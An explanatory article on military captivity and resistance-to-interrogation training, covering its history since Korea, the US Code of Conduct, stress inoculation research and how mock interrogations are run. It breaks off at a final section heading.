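# Stress Inoculation and Resistance-to-Interrogation Training for Military Personnel

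## What captivity training is and where it came from

Captivity training teaches military personnel how to get through capture, detention and interrogation by an enemy. Nearly everyone in the American, British and Canadian forces receives a little of it, as a lecture, a film or an online course. A far smaller group goes through the practical version, in which instructors take the trainees prisoner and interrogate them as an enemy would. The theory is that controlled exposure to captivity builds resistance to real captivity.

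The training goes by several names. Americans treat it as the resistance part of a longer course called SERE (Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape); in the British version of the acronym, the last word is "Extraction". The Baha Mousa Inquiry, a British public inquiry that reported in 2011 on the death of an Iraqi detainee in army custody, listed "resistance to interrogation" and "conduct after capture" under the resistance part. Australia has replaced the name "resistance to interrogation" with "conduct after capture", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Conduct After Capture Training Support Services*, and Canada made the same change to its instructors' title.

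How much training a person gets depends on their risk of capture. The Department of Defense's *Code of Conduct (CoC) Training and Education* (2001) describes the American scheme, which has had three levels since 1984. Level A is for every recruit. Level B is for people at moderate risk, such as ground combat units and anyone stationed near the front line. Level C is for those at high risk: combat aircrews, who may come down in enemy territory; special operations forces, who are sent there; and military attachés, the officers posted to embassies.

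The levels also differ in what they teach. Level A trainees learn the rules of conduct and their basic meaning. Level B adds the phases of an interrogation, the interrogator's aims and weaknesses, and ways to claim to be unable to answer. Level C adds ruses that a prisoner can still use when coercion has made those claims impossible to keep up, and teaches how to run a secret prisoners' organisation.

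Britain had a similar system of levels in 2003. The Baha Mousa Inquiry describes level 1 as a yearly theoretical briefing, and levels 2 and 3 as practical training given only to the people most at risk of capture. The practical levels included some treatment that breaches the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners of war, to show trainees what an unscrupulous enemy might do. Almost all the controversy over captivity training concerns practical training of this kind.

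### From evasion to the camps in Korea

During the Second World War, training emphasized avoiding capture and, failing that, escaping. MI9, a branch of British military intelligence under Norman Crockatt, ran a training school in London and sent instructors to air bases to teach crews how to evade the enemy after baling out. It also designed escape equipment, including silk maps and compasses hidden in uniforms. When the United States entered the war, MI9 staff took their methods to Washington, and the Americans set up a counterpart, MIS-X.

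The Korean War (1950–53) moved the emphasis to what happens after capture. The official American inquiry, *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, 1955), counted 7,190 Americans captured and 2,730 dead in the camps. That death rate of 38 per cent was the worst since the Revolutionary War. The North Koreans and Chinese sought military information, converts and propaganda all at once. An interrogator would have a man write a short account of his life, demand a longer one, then accuse him of lying over any discrepancy. Captors removed natural leaders from the camps as they emerged, and gave tobacco, sweets and mail to prisoners who cooperated.

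Much of this appeared to work. The Committee found that many Americans had signed or written something for their captors. Of 78 men put under duress over germ warfare allegations, 38 signed confessions. Only a handful of prisoners stayed completely silent under military questioning. At the end of the war, 21 American soldiers and one British soldier declined to go home, according to the Asian Review of Books' *The Interrogation Rooms of the Korean War*, and the word "brainwashing" entered public debate.

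An estimate that one in three of the prisoners had collaborated caught the press's attention. Albert Biderman, a sociologist with long experience of military affairs, attacked it in his book *March to Calumny* (1963). According to a contemporary review, TIME's *Collaboration in Korea*, Biderman traced the estimate to military officials who were eager to prove that the Army needed more discipline. He argued that most of the "collaboration" was trivial or unavoidable. For instance, captors would let men write home only on paper printed with doves of peace. Biderman thought that only twelve of the 4,000-odd returned prisoners had succumbed to brainwashing, and that the group as a whole had behaved about as well as prisoners generally do.

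The Committee's own figures are much closer to Biderman's view than to the headlines. Of the 4,428 Americans who came back, investigators questioned the conduct of 565 and cleared or dropped 373 of those cases. That left 192 suspects, or one in 23, and by July 1955 courts-martial had convicted six. The Committee also concluded that most prisoners had met heavy indoctrination rather than brainwashing. Much of the dispute was about definitions, because the number of collaborators is large if any signature or broadcast counts but small if only informing on comrades or willing service to the enemy does. All of these counts leave out the men who died.

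The two accounts differ most over the cause. The Committee blamed ignorance, because it thought many prisoners knew too little about communism or their own country to answer their instructors, whereas some factory workers who had heard the communist case at home dismissed it. Biderman saw less of a failing to explain. In his account, some of the worst collaboration came from men who had resisted hardest, drawn more punishment than they could bear and then collapsed. If he is right, the training was meant to correct something that was partly ordinary human behaviour under extreme pressure, and a course that taught only defiance could make matters worse.

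### The Code of Conduct

In May 1955 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Committee for a simple code for how Americans should behave as prisoners. Each service had its own regulations, but there was no common standard. The Committee heard from former prisoners, interrogation specialists and psychiatrists, who were divided.

Some favored the so-called Spartan code, under which prisoners would give only the "big four" that the Geneva Conventions require: name, rank, service number and date of birth. Interrogation specialists answered that this was impossible, since everyone has a breaking point and nearly every prisoner in Korea had disclosed something. The opposite proposal was to let prisoners sign or say whatever their captors wanted, with the United States announcing in advance that all such statements were worthless. The Committee rejected this partly because the Soviet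 bloc had entered a reservation to the Geneva Conventions under which prisoners convicted of war crimes lost the Conventions' protection, and a signed confession made a conviction easy to obtain.

The compromise was a defence in depth. A prisoner would first try to give only the big four (name, rank, service number and date of birth). If coercion forced him beyond that, he would fall back through successive positions, for which he needed training. At the last, he would still refuse to disclose vital military information or be disloyal to his country, service or comrades.

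President Eisenhower issued the Code of Conduct on 17 August 1955. It consists of six short articles in the first person:

- The first commits the service member to defend the country, at the cost of life if need be.
- The second forbids voluntary surrender.
- The third requires continued resistance "by all means available", including attempts to escape, and rules out parole (a promise not to escape or fight, given in return for privileges) and special favours.
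- The fourth demands loyalty to fellow prisoners and obedience to the senior one among them.
- The fifth deals with interrogation. After giving the big four, the prisoner promises: "I will evade answering further questions to the utmost of my ability." The prisoner also promises to make no disloyal statement.
- The sixth affirms personal responsibility and trust in God and the United States.

The Code has changed little since. In 1988 President Reagan made its language gender-neutral, according to a Department of Defense pamphlet. A smaller edit, more important for interrogation, was the removal of "only" from the rule on what a prisoner may say. The 1955 text had the prisoner "bound to give only" the big four, while the version in the 2001 instruction has "required to give". The change reflects the long argument over how literally to take the rule.

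The Committee did not expect the Code to work by itself. It judged that the services had done far too little to prepare people for interrogation and called for a special programme to teach "the ways and means of resisting enemy interrogators". The Air Force added resistance training to the courses at its survival school in Nevada, and by the late 1950s the Navy was running a twelve-day course in Maine.

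### British courses and their descendants

Britain also introduced formal training in conduct after capture once some 946 of its prisoners had come home from Korea, according to Sergio Miller, a retired Intelligence Corps officer, in Wavell Room's *What to expect if you are captured by Russian forces* (2024). The courses ran at the Intelligence Corps depot at Ashford in Kent and used what later became known as the five techniques: hooding, stress positions, loud noise, sleep deprivation, and deprivation of food and drink. Britain has since banned its forces from using these on prisoners. In 2008 it merged the resistance courses with the Navy and Air Force survival schools into one organisation at RAF St Mawgan in Cornwall.

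Canada's training came directly from Britain's. According to Bordie Lawrence, of the Canadian Conduct After Capture Training Centre, it began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when members of Joint Task Force 2, the country's top special forces unit, started resistance training with British support. British instructors staffed the first Canadian instructor course in 2005. Canadians ran a course on their own a year later, and the centre opened in Kingston, Ontario, in 2008. It now teaches three levels much like the American ones: a yearly online course for everyone, a one-day presentation for people about to deploy, and a practical course held only at Kingston. Former captives speak to the students.

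Canada also exchanges students and instructors with Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Agreement among these countries' programmes is weak support for the method, because the countries have learned it from one another. Sweden and Estonia also run captivity courses.

### What counts as resistance

Prisoners can resist interrogation in several ways. They may say nothing, talk about trivia until their unit's plans are out of date, or give up small facts to protect a large one. They may answer military questions but refuse to read a statement on camera, or break under torture and then resist again the next day. A course could succeed at teaching one of these and fail at the rest, so the claim that training "improves resistance" means little until someone specifies which kind.

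The fullest public account of captivity training is the 2001 American instruction. The Department of Defense no longer lists it as current, and the department's *Personnel Recovery (PR) Education and Training* (2016) is a controlled document, so outsiders can only guess how much of the older doctrine still applies.

That doctrine describes it as unrealistic to expect a prisoner to spend years reciting the big four, and it allows talk about health, letters home and the running of the camp. On anything else, the prisoner should disclose as little as possible, pleading a poor memory, ignorance, earlier orders or failure to understand the question. The rule on propaganda is stricter. The prisoner must try to avoid making confessions, broadcasts or appeals to other prisoners, even under physical and mental coercion.

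The instruction acknowledges that a skilled interrogator who uses every available method of coercion short of killing the prisoner will probably obtain some compliance from anyone. The prisoner must then "bounce back" and resist afresh at the next session, because being forced to give one answer does not justify giving another. Prisoners should likewise distinguish willing collaborators from those who complied only after torture, and help the latter regain their strength and resume resisting. The guidance on interrogation does not treat delay as a goal in itself, and it sets no number of hours or days for which a prisoner must hold out.

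The advice is less strict outside war. Someone detained by a hostile government should keep asking for a consular official and talk only about health and going home, in the hope of becoming useless to the captor. A hostage of terrorists should stay calm and build some rapport by talking about family or sport. As far as the public can tell, American doctrine therefore seeks limited disclosure, refusal of propaganda and recovery after giving way, with the balance depending on the captor. The Canadian and Australian statements of purpose add the aim of coming through captivity with one's dignity intact, which has little to do with protecting secrets.

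### The claim behind the training

Nothing so far shows that rehearsal produces any of this. When the Committee recommended training in 1955, it relied on the judgement of experienced officers and former prisoners, and the former prisoners urged it most strongly. Their opinion deserves weight, but they were describing training they wished they had received.

The reasoning later became more explicit. The US Army training manual *Prisoner of War Resistance* (1981) says that capture brings shock, that a soldier must overcome it at once in order to resist, and that proper training can decide whether a prisoner walks out of the camp or leaves it "feet first". According to Miller, the British similarly reasoned that people who had already experienced hooding, stress positions and white noise would be better prepared if communist forces captured them. This is stress inoculation, in which exposure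 to manageable stress is meant to protect people against greater stress. The psychologist William McGuire's inoculation against persuasion uses the same medical metaphor, but it gives people weakened arguments against their beliefs so that they can withstand stronger ones.

The argument for captivity training rests on a series of assumptions. It assumes that mock captivity resembles real captivity closely enough to make capture familiar, that familiarity reduces the shock, that a less shocked prisoner copes better and thinks more clearly, and that a prisoner who thinks clearly gives the captor less information. Any of these steps could hold while the next one fails. For example, a trained prisoner might find capture familiar and cope with it well, but still talk.

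## How stress inoculation works and what trials have found

The British reasoning behind captivity training after Korea relied on exposure to harsh treatment. In stress inoculation training, the method that psychologists have tested, exposure comes last, after trainees have learned how stress affects them and rehearsed ways to handle it. The clinical psychologist Donald Meichenbaum and a colleague developed it in the early 1970s to treat phobias. Others have since applied it to exam nerves, public speaking, medical procedures and diving.

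The inoculation metaphor implies that the stress should be strong enough to make trainees use their defences but not so strong that it overwhelms them. Sean Robson and Thomas Manacapilli, who reviewed the method for the US Air Force in RAND's *Enhancing Performance Under Stress* (2014), observed that military courses often make people work under stress but give much less attention to the skills that would help them do so. A course that puts trainees under stress without teaching those skills is not stress inoculation.

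### The three phases

Meichenbaum's three phases are conceptualization, skill acquisition and rehearsal, and application and follow-through. Suppose a pilot is preparing for captors who will shout at her and then leave her alone for hours.

In conceptualization, the trainer helps the pilot understand the problem by asking how she has reacted to shouting in the past. She may recall that her heart races, that she thinks "I can't stand this", and that she starts talking to make it stop. Meichenbaum's early clients similarly learned to see anxiety as bodily arousal combined with the discouraging things they told themselves. Trainees can also do a well-practised task twice, once in quiet and once amid noise and flashing lights, to see how stress affects their performance. The pilot aims to notice her reaction early and treat a racing heart as a signal to do something about it.

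Next the pilot learns coping skills. PHCoE's *Stress Inoculation Training for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2021), a brief from an American military health centre, lists the usual ones, which include relaxation, problem-solving, positive self-talk and cognitive restructuring (questioning a thought that makes matters worse). To cope with the shouting, she learns to breathe slowly and to replace "he is about to hurt me" with "he is shouting because he wants a quick answer". To cope with the isolation, she plans a routine that divides up the hours. She also decides in advance which questions she will answer and how she will decline the rest. She practises all this in calm conditions, in her imagination and in role play.

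The stress begins only in the application phase. An instructor might raise his voice for a minute while the pilot practises her refusals, then for ten minutes, and later leave her alone in a bare room for an hour. Afterwards they go over what worked. The psychologists Keinan and Friedland, cited in a RAND review, recommend raising the intensity only after each success. Introducing several stressors at once early on can interfere with learning the skills.

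Keinan and Friedland also recommend setting a limit on stress and telling trainees about it in advance, because otherwise they may come to expect something worse than they will ever meet. Captivity training cannot easily follow this advice, because not knowing how long captivity will last or how bad it will get is a large part of being a prisoner.

### Why it might work

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which would lead to different results. The simplest is familiarity. A stressor that someone has experienced before is less novel and more predictable, so it should provoke a weaker mental and physical reaction. If familiarity were the only mechanism, exposure would work without teaching skills, and the benefit would shrink as the real event differed more from the training.

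Some evidence suggests that exposure to pressure alone may not be enough. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues) describes an experiment by Oudejans and Pijpers with darts players. Those who had practised throwing under pressure kept up their scores in a later test under pressure, while those who had only experienced the pressure got worse. Both groups were still anxious at the later test. The practice seems to have taught players to throw well while anxious, which is not what we would expect if familiarity with pressure were what helped.

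Stress inoculation may also work by building confidence. People who have coped once may expect to cope again, and that belief may help them do so. If so, succeeding in practice matters most, and even a realistic course would do harm if nobody coped with it. Confidence should also carry over to unrehearsed stressors more readily than familiarity does.

Automatic habits would work differently, by letting the right response come without thought. Trainers sometimes build them by having people repeat a task well past the point of proficiency, which psychologists call overlearning. Performance should then hold up even when the trainee is as frightened as anyone else, but only for the response practised and only while the habit lasts. Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, found from pooled studies that the extra retention from overlearning disappears after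 about five or six weeks, though more slowly for physical tasks. A captivity course taken years before capture could therefore hardly depend on overlearning.

Overlearning also seems poorly suited to interrogation. Keinan and Friedland advise against it where several well-learned responses compete, and a prisoner has to choose between silence, pleading ignorance and harmless talk as the questions change. It might still suit a few fixed responses, such as refusing to read a statement on camera.

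Finally, training may change how people interpret their own arousal. In modern theories of stress, a situation is stressful to the extent that people think they cannot cope with it. A trained prisoner might take a pounding heart as a sign of readiness rather than panic. Performance could then improve even if the body's reaction stayed just as strong or grew stronger. This makes it hard to judge training by cortisol, a stress hormone that researchers can measure in saliva. Cortisol should rise less if training works by making stress familiar, but it could rise by any amount if training works by changing how people interpret their arousal.

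All four mechanisms could operate together, and few studies have tried to separate the parts of the method. RAND's reviewers found only one randomized comparison of each phase with the complete programme, a study of occupational stress among nurses. The complete programme worked best, and teaching skills contributed most. The darts result suggests that practice matters more. These findings do not really conflict, because the nursing study measured stress at work and the darts study measured performance of a physical skill.

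### What the pooled studies show

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 controlled studies with 1,837 participants. It reported the effects as correlations, where 0 means training made no difference. The correlation was 0.51 for reducing anxiety about a particular task such as an exam, 0.37 for reducing general anxiety at the time, and 0.30 for improving performance.

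If half the people in a population do well, a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about 65 per cent of trained people doing well, against 35 per cent of untrained people. For a correlation of 0.51, the figures are about 75 and 25 per cent. These are substantial effects for a psychological intervention, but the training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance.

The figure for performance is also the least certain. It comes from eleven comparisons in seven studies, whereas the figure for general anxiety comes from forty comparisons. The only one of the eleven made outside a laboratory, which involved students learning to cope with tests, produced by far the largest effect (0.85). The other ten average 0.24. The study closest to military work, with 37 divers, found almost no effect on performance (0.05).

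Saunders and colleagues also looked for conditions that made the training work better or worse:

- **Type of practice.** Acting out the coping skills improved performance much more than imagining them did (0.48 against 0.16), although the higher figure comes from only three comparisons. For anxiety about the task, imagination worked better.
- **Number of sessions.** More sessions reduced anxiety further but brought no extra improvement in performance. Even a single session lowered anxiety somewhat.
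- **Group size.** Performance improved more in smaller groups.
- **Trainers.** Those without a doctorate got slightly better results than those with one. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the less experienced trainers were typically master's students working under academic supervision.
- **Comparison group.** Training reduced anxiety more when the control group had no contact with the researchers than when it spent the same time on some other activity. Part of the benefit probably came from receiving attention.

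Saunders and colleagues could not test whether graded practice helps, because hardly any of the studies had used it. This gap matters because practice under rising stress is the part of Meichenbaum's method that captivity training most resembles. Saunders and colleagues also treated several results from the same study as independent, which exaggerates the statistical significance but does not change the average effects.

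Low and colleagues reviewed studies of pressure training, which is closer to what captivity courses do. In this training, people practise a real skill under simulated pressure, such as a coach's judgement, the chance of winning money or, for police officers, an opponent who shoots back. The review found fourteen studies, ten in sport and four in law enforcement, with 394 participants in total. The control groups practised just as much, but without the pressure.

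Across all fourteen studies, the trained groups did better under pressure than the untrained groups by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. One study of police SWAT trainees had such a large effect that it distorted the average. Without it, the advantage was 0.67 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.94), which means that the average trained person does better than about three-quarters of untrained people.

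In one study, people who had practised golf putting under pressure holed about 2.5 more putts out of 25 than the control group. In another, police officers who had trained under pressure were 14 per cent more accurate when firing at an opponent.

On the same scale, the performance effect that Saunders and colleagues found is about 0.62. The agreement is encouraging because the two reviews cover quite different training and tasks. Neither review establishes how long the benefit lasts in the field. Only one of the fourteen pressure-training studies retested people later, and researchers generally tested the same skill under the same sort of pressure used in training. For example, police officers faced soap bullets in both training and testing. Programmes of more than five sessions had the smallest average effect, 0.42, but there were only three of them, and their results varied so much that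 the true effect could be zero or very large.

A prisoner's task also differs from putting or shooting. Success may mean saying less, for days, to an interrogator who is looking for any approach that works. Neither meta-analysis measured performance on a task like this.

### Trials with military personnel

The military trials, several of which appear in the RAND review, had broadly similar results, and it is just as uncertain what they would mean for a prisoner. Military personnel with no flying experience did better in a flying task after stress inoculation, according to both aircraft data and instructors' ratings, although they reported about as much stress as the control group. In another experiment, people who learned psychological skills increased the time they could hold their breath in cold water from 25 seconds to 44, while an untrained group's time fell from 24 seconds to 21.

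A trial in Air Force basic training found no effect on graduation rates. It was a hard test of the method, because the Air Force had already referred all the participants for psychological evaluation, and more than half of the discharges were for medical reasons. The result is still a warning that a course can teach coping skills without changing the outcome the service cares about.

Later trials have looked at more demanding military work. *The Benefit of Mental Skills Training on Performance and Stress Response* found that Marines on a reconnaissance course who learned mental skills had a weaker stress response and performed better on operational and cognitive tasks than Marines who had the usual training. The researchers tested two mental skills programmes, and neither was clearly better.

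In Canada, soldiers who already knew a breathing technique practised it for half an hour on each of three days while playing a stressful video game in a darkened military ambulance, with equipment monitoring their heart rate and skin conductance. *Using Biofeedback while Immersed in a Stressful Videogame* reports that this improved their stress management more than the usual training did. The design is close to Meichenbaum's sequence because the soldiers learned the skill before using it under stress.

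Pre-deployment programmes usually aim instead to protect mental health. Hourani, Tueller and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Preventing Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, developed and tested one to help personnel cope with combat and reduce the harm from traumatic experiences. Its core was teaching soldiers a couple of basic breathing exercises to lower their physiological arousal, as Hourani described in *Dr. Laurel L. Hourani Video (Text Version)*.

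There is evidence that such exercises calm the body. *Relaxation training assisted by heart rate variability biofeedback* (2015) describes a randomized trial of a pre-deployment protocol in which personnel learned to relax using feedback on their heart rhythm. In a combat simulation afterwards, the interval between heartbeats varied more in the trained group than in the control group, a sign of lower arousal. It is less certain that being calmer improves performance. Driskell and Mullen found that relaxation training reliably reduces self-reported anxiety, but had too little evidence to judge its effect on performance.

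Many other trials measure only what participants say about themselves. In a Chinese study, 201 military personnel took a coping course and 195 did not. According to *Resilience enhancement interventions for disaster rescue workers*, the trained group reported more problem-solving and help-seeking and less avoidance immediately after the course. People who have just taken a course on coping know which answers sound right, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would behave under threat.

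Two trials of other methods followed people into real stress. In one, soldiers did exercises before deployment that trained them to attend to threats. Psychiatric News' *Could Cognitive Training Before Deployment Prevent PTSD in Soldiers?* reported that this could prevent one case of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) for every 22 soldiers trained. In *Cognitive Resilience Training to Prevent PTSD and Major Depressive Disorder*, Wild, Tyson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 570 student paramedics to a six-week online resilience course or a comparison condition. A year later, those who had taken the course were less likely to have developed PTSD or major depression. Preparation can evidently protect people's health, which is one purpose of captivity training, but a prisoner who stays healthy may still give captors information.

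The most recent military trial, reported in *Select them well, train them better!* (Mair, Michels and colleagues, 2026), followed candidates for the German army's special forces from 2023 to 2025 and measured performance as well as attitudes. One group trained in psychological hardiness, teamwork and performance. The other learned muscle relaxation and breathing techniques, much like those taught in many pre-deployment courses. The first group scored higher in close-quarters battle and hand-to-hand combat, and its members' ratings of their own hardiness and attitude to work also improved.

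This suggests that breathing exercises alone are not the best preparation for fighting, but the trial was not fully randomized, and two of the investigators had devised the concept they were testing. The number of candidates is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how precise the results are. This problem is likely to recur in research on elite units.

### The Estonian captivity study

Unlike these trials, a small Estonian study took place during captivity training. Kaelep (2025) analysed its results at the University of Tartu in *Isiksuseomaduste ja stressimaandamistehnikate seosed osalejate stressitasemega vangistusväljaõppes*.

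In April 2024, 21 members of the Estonian Defence Forces joined the study during a SERE course, and 18 completed it. Eleven of the 18 had volunteered for an extra 90-minute session on coping with stress, and seven had not. The session explained the stress reaction and taught breathing techniques, muscle relaxation, mindfulness and visualization. Volunteers also received a 14-minute practice video, but nobody recorded how much they used it. Everyone then did the same field exercise, which lasted about ten days and included about twelve hours of mock captivity.

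The researchers took saliva samples at noon, in the evening and the next morning to measure each person's normal cortisol level. They took more at 21:00 and 01:00 during the captivity exercise, just after mock interrogations, and a last one after the exercise ended. Kaelep hypothesized that the trained group would show a smaller stress response, but its cortisol rose more, by a median of 11.27 nanomoles per litre compared with 6.17 in the untrained group.

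The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would appear about four times in a hundred. The two groups did not differ significantly at any single measurement or in total cortisol over the whole period. Neuroticism and self-rated resilience did not predict how much a person's cortisol rose.

The two groups' ratings of how they coped were mixed, though Kaelep summarizes the trained group's as similar to or better than the untrained group's. On a five-point scale, the trained group gave a median of 4 for using stress-reduction techniques learned earlier, against 1 in the untrained group. The trained group also reported fewer thoughts of quitting. However, the untrained participants rated themselves higher on withholding information that could endanger themselves (5 against 3) or their fellow prisoners (5 against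 4). The groups were equally satisfied with their performance. None of the differences remained significant after Kaelep corrected for the number of questions.

Kaelep suggests that a stronger cortisol response may reflect alertness and readiness to act rather than poor coping. This is plausible and fits the idea that training changes how people interpret arousal. But the explanation came after the result had contradicted the hypothesis, and self-selection is a simpler one. People who volunteer for a coping course may be more worried about captivity than their comrades, or more determined to do well. Either could raise their cortisol even if the session had no effect.

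The study's small size is an equally serious problem. With seven people in the untrained group, one or two unusual reactions can shift the median considerably. A study this small can reliably detect only large effects, so the session may have had other effects that were missed. A larger trial with random assignment would address both problems.

The participants' comments may be more immediately useful to trainers. Many found uncertainty and losing track of time harder to bear than cold or forced positions. When the stress was greatest, controlled breathing was often the only technique they could still manage, because the more elaborate ones took too much concentration. Some admitted answering more than they needed to. The study relied on trainees' own accounts of what they had withheld, so it cannot show whether either group told the interrogators less.

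## How a mock interrogation is built and run

Captivity courses try to be frightening enough to resemble real captivity, but not so frightening that trainees can't practise what they have learned. Most details are secret, but enough is public about two courses, held half a century apart, to describe what a trainee goes through in each.

The older example is the US Air Force survival course. *Performance of American POWs in the Vietnam War* (Arcuri, 2005) summarizes its April 1969 syllabus. The course lasted 15 days and included 11 hours of classroom instruction on the Code of Conduct and 37 hours of practice in applying it. The practice included a 20-hour "laboratory" in isolation and interrogation and a 12-hour one in resisting as a group. The syllabus was based on the assumption that no likely enemy would obey the Geneva Conventions.

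The other is the Swedish armed forces' course for high-risk personnel. *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* (Wisén, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a two-week course, with a week of teaching followed by about 24 hours of captivity.

### In the classroom

The American classroom lessons covered the stages of captivity, the Geneva Conventions, how captors exploit prisoners, how prisoners organize themselves, and how they resist interrogation. A graduate of the US Navy's course, writing in Washington Monthly, remembered a week of lectures and films. One film showed the North Vietnamese capturing an American pilot, and the writer found its interrogator absurdly "professional".

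Swedish trainees learn to make themselves valuable to a captor and to use information strategically to stay valuable. This is almost the opposite of the American advice for peacetime detention, which is to become useless to the captor. Both could be right, since a captor may either release or kill a prisoner who is of no use.

Some courses hold a mock detention before the lessons. The US Joint Personnel Recovery Agency's *Pre-Academic Laboratory (PREAL) Operating Instructions* (2002) describe one such exercise, which simulated detention by a foreign government in peacetime. It was meant to correct trainees' preconceptions and show them how much they had to learn. The US Army's 1981 manual also suggests starting with a mild detention, followed by teaching without added stress and then a harder exercise. This gradual increase in difficulty fits stress inoculation better than one long ordeal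 would.

### The quarrel over the big four

For years the American services disagreed about what a trainee should say under interrogation. The committee behind the Code had meant the big four to be only a prisoner's first position, but the Code mentioned no fallback. *The Armed Forces Code of Conduct* (Lamar, Merritt and Sawhill, 1974) reports that the committee's acting chairman wanted to quote the Geneva Convention word for word and expected the training guidance to explain the rest.

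The Army, Navy and Marine Corps took the article literally. The Army taught that a soldier who said anything beyond the big four could face disciplinary action, and it didn't train him for what to do when he could no longer hold out. The Air Force thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to stick to four facts under torture. It taught its aircrews a second line of resistance, such as a cover story, and pointed out that the committee had recommended more specialized training for some units. Samuel Johnson, an Air Force officer who trained in 1958, recalled learning both methods and being warned that prisoners in Korea had found a cover story harder to keep up than the big four.

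That warning is one of the better arguments for the single line. A prisoner who only repeats four facts has no lies to keep consistent, and interrogators in Korea had seized on any discrepancy. The rule was also simple and traditional, and it gave every service the same standard. But it gave a prisoner no plan for what to do once he had been forced to say more. A former prisoner recalled that one Navy school told students to tell the truth if they broke, because they would then be able to give the same answer again. He thought this was very bad advice.

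Navy pilots often attended the Air Force school as well as their own service's courses, so they could learn both doctrines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the dispute. McNamara considered it moot because he thought no training could adequately prepare a person for captivity. The Chiefs eventually reached what Arcuri calls a compromise, but the Air Force lost on the main point. A Defense Department directive of 8 July 1964 imposed a single doctrine and barred official teaching of a second. *The Code of Conduct in Relation to International Law* adds that the services had ninety days to submit their own instructions for carrying it out. Within a month of the directive, North Vietnam had captured its first American pilot.

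The directive did not make the teaching uniform. An Air Force colonel who trained in May 1965, ten months after the directive, still received advice about a cover story. The single line also left ordinary questions unanswered. In one Navy class, a student asked whether a prisoner who wrote home would give away his wife's name and address, and the instructor did not know.

By the late 1960s the Navy was moving away from the strict rule. A Navy officer told Lamar and colleagues that the reasons included testimony from an escaped prisoner and a ruling by the Navy's chief lawyer that the Code was not legally binding. The word "only" was removed from the Code in 1977. Under a new directive that replaced the 1964 one in 1980, prisoners who gave way under coercion were to recover and resist again. By then many prisoners in Hanoi had tried both the old doctrine and the new one.

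Lamar and colleagues concluded that only the Air Force had consistently taught the article as its drafters intended. All three were Air Force colonels and former prisoners, so they knew the problem firsthand but were also parties to the dispute. The guidance they quote allows a prisoner to discuss his health and the running of the camp, but it doesn't go as far as allowing a cover story. The committee's own plan for successive positions is better evidence for their conclusion.

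### Capture and the holding cell

A mock capture works best if it comes as a surprise. Instructors seized one Swedish group as it returned from 48 hours of exercises, expecting a day off. In the American PREAL exercise, an instructor playing a friendly local drove the trainees to a checkpoint, where guards stopped the vehicle, hooded and handcuffed the trainees, and took them away. The guards then searched them, removed their belongings and dressed them in prison uniforms. In a first interrogation of only five to seven minutes, interrogators asked them for basic facts.

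Not every course guaranteed this experience. The Navy introduced individual mock interrogations in 1959, but its instructors interrogated only the trainees they caught during the evasion exercise, so those who hid best missed the practice in resisting. The Marine Corps course had no mock prison camp, on the orders of the commandant.

Between interrogations, Swedish trainees wait in a large, unfurnished concrete room, watched by a hostile guard. They wear prisoners' clothing and sometimes a hood, and there are unpleasant smells and noises. They spend part of the time with other trainees and part alone. In the American exercise, isolation was meant to have trainees experience boredom, hunger and fear of the unknown, and to show them how much they needed to communicate with one another.

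### The interrogations

The Swedes call each scenario a ploy. The trainee faces it alone, and its length and intensity depend partly on how he responds. Instructors shout, threaten, insult, give false information, pose moral dilemmas and try to set trainees against one another. They have stopped using rough handling, stress positions and cold because of the risk of injury.

American courses have used more force. In the Vietnam era, according to a history that Arcuri quotes, guards could strike trainees with an open, gloved hand, and some trainees received electric shocks to make them sign confessions. The PREAL exercise also used physical pressures, with limits on how long and in what weather instructors could apply them.

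Its first full round of interrogation lasted up to an hour. The interrogator was usually friendly or businesslike and asked about a wide range of subjects. The interrogators then pooled their notes, and in the second round they could confront a trainee with contradictions between his own answers or between his story and his comrades'. A trainee might learn that a harmless-looking answer had given the interrogator something to use against a friend. He might also have to watch another trainee suffer because he himself had refused to cooperate.

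The later scenes tested the group. Its members had to choose one person for early release, but the captors then picked someone else, usually the senior officer. Instructors playing American reporters then held a press conference and tried to persuade the prisoners that they only wanted to get the true story out. This gave trainees practice in refusing to make propaganda for people who seemed to be on their side.

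The role-players who ask the questions are usually not professional interrogators. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2008) found that those in American courses typically had neither the training nor the qualifications to obtain reliable intelligence. Their job is to teach resistance, so they can make a session frightening and instructive without being good at extracting secrets. A trainee who holds out against them has not necessarily shown that he could resist an expert.

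### Keeping the exercise under control

An interrogator absorbed in a role may misjudge how the trainee is coping. The PREAL instructions warned interrogators that tiredness, anger and frustration would affect how they saw a trainee. The instructions told them to keep asking themselves how the trainee was and whether the pressure was helping him learn. If a trainee became violent, the interrogator had to leave the scene without trying to subdue him.

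Two supervisors managed the exercise. The controller was responsible for safety and for setting trainees problems of the right difficulty, and could join the role-play if that would help. The coordinator stayed out of the role-play, watched from a control centre, kept a log, and judged the behaviour of both instructors and trainees. A psychologist and a medic were also on hand. Where possible, the medic treated trainees without interrupting the role-play.

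In a real emergency, such as illness, trainees could interrupt the exercise by saying an agreed phrase, usually "flight surgeon" (a military doctor for aircrews). They were not meant to use it for ordinary discomfort. The interrogator would ask the trainee to repeat the phrase and, if the trainee did, would call the supervisors at once. Supervisors could not rely on the phrase alone, since a tired and disoriented person may not think to use it.

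Much of the work of running mock interrogations was finding the right amount of pressure. Too little would lead trainees to underestimate real captivity, while too much could produce learned helplessness, in which people who have suffered harm they could not stop give up even when action would help. According to the instructions, learned helplessness would leave trainees less prepared than they were before the course.

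Yet the same instructions told guards to keep trainees dependent on them, to build up "the psychological stress of helplessness". These aims are compatible only if the trainee feels controlled in most respects but discovers that some of his own actions still work. Interrogators were supposed to back off and consult the supervisors if they saw that a trainee was badly frustrated and resisting poorly.

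### Why instructors help trainees succeed

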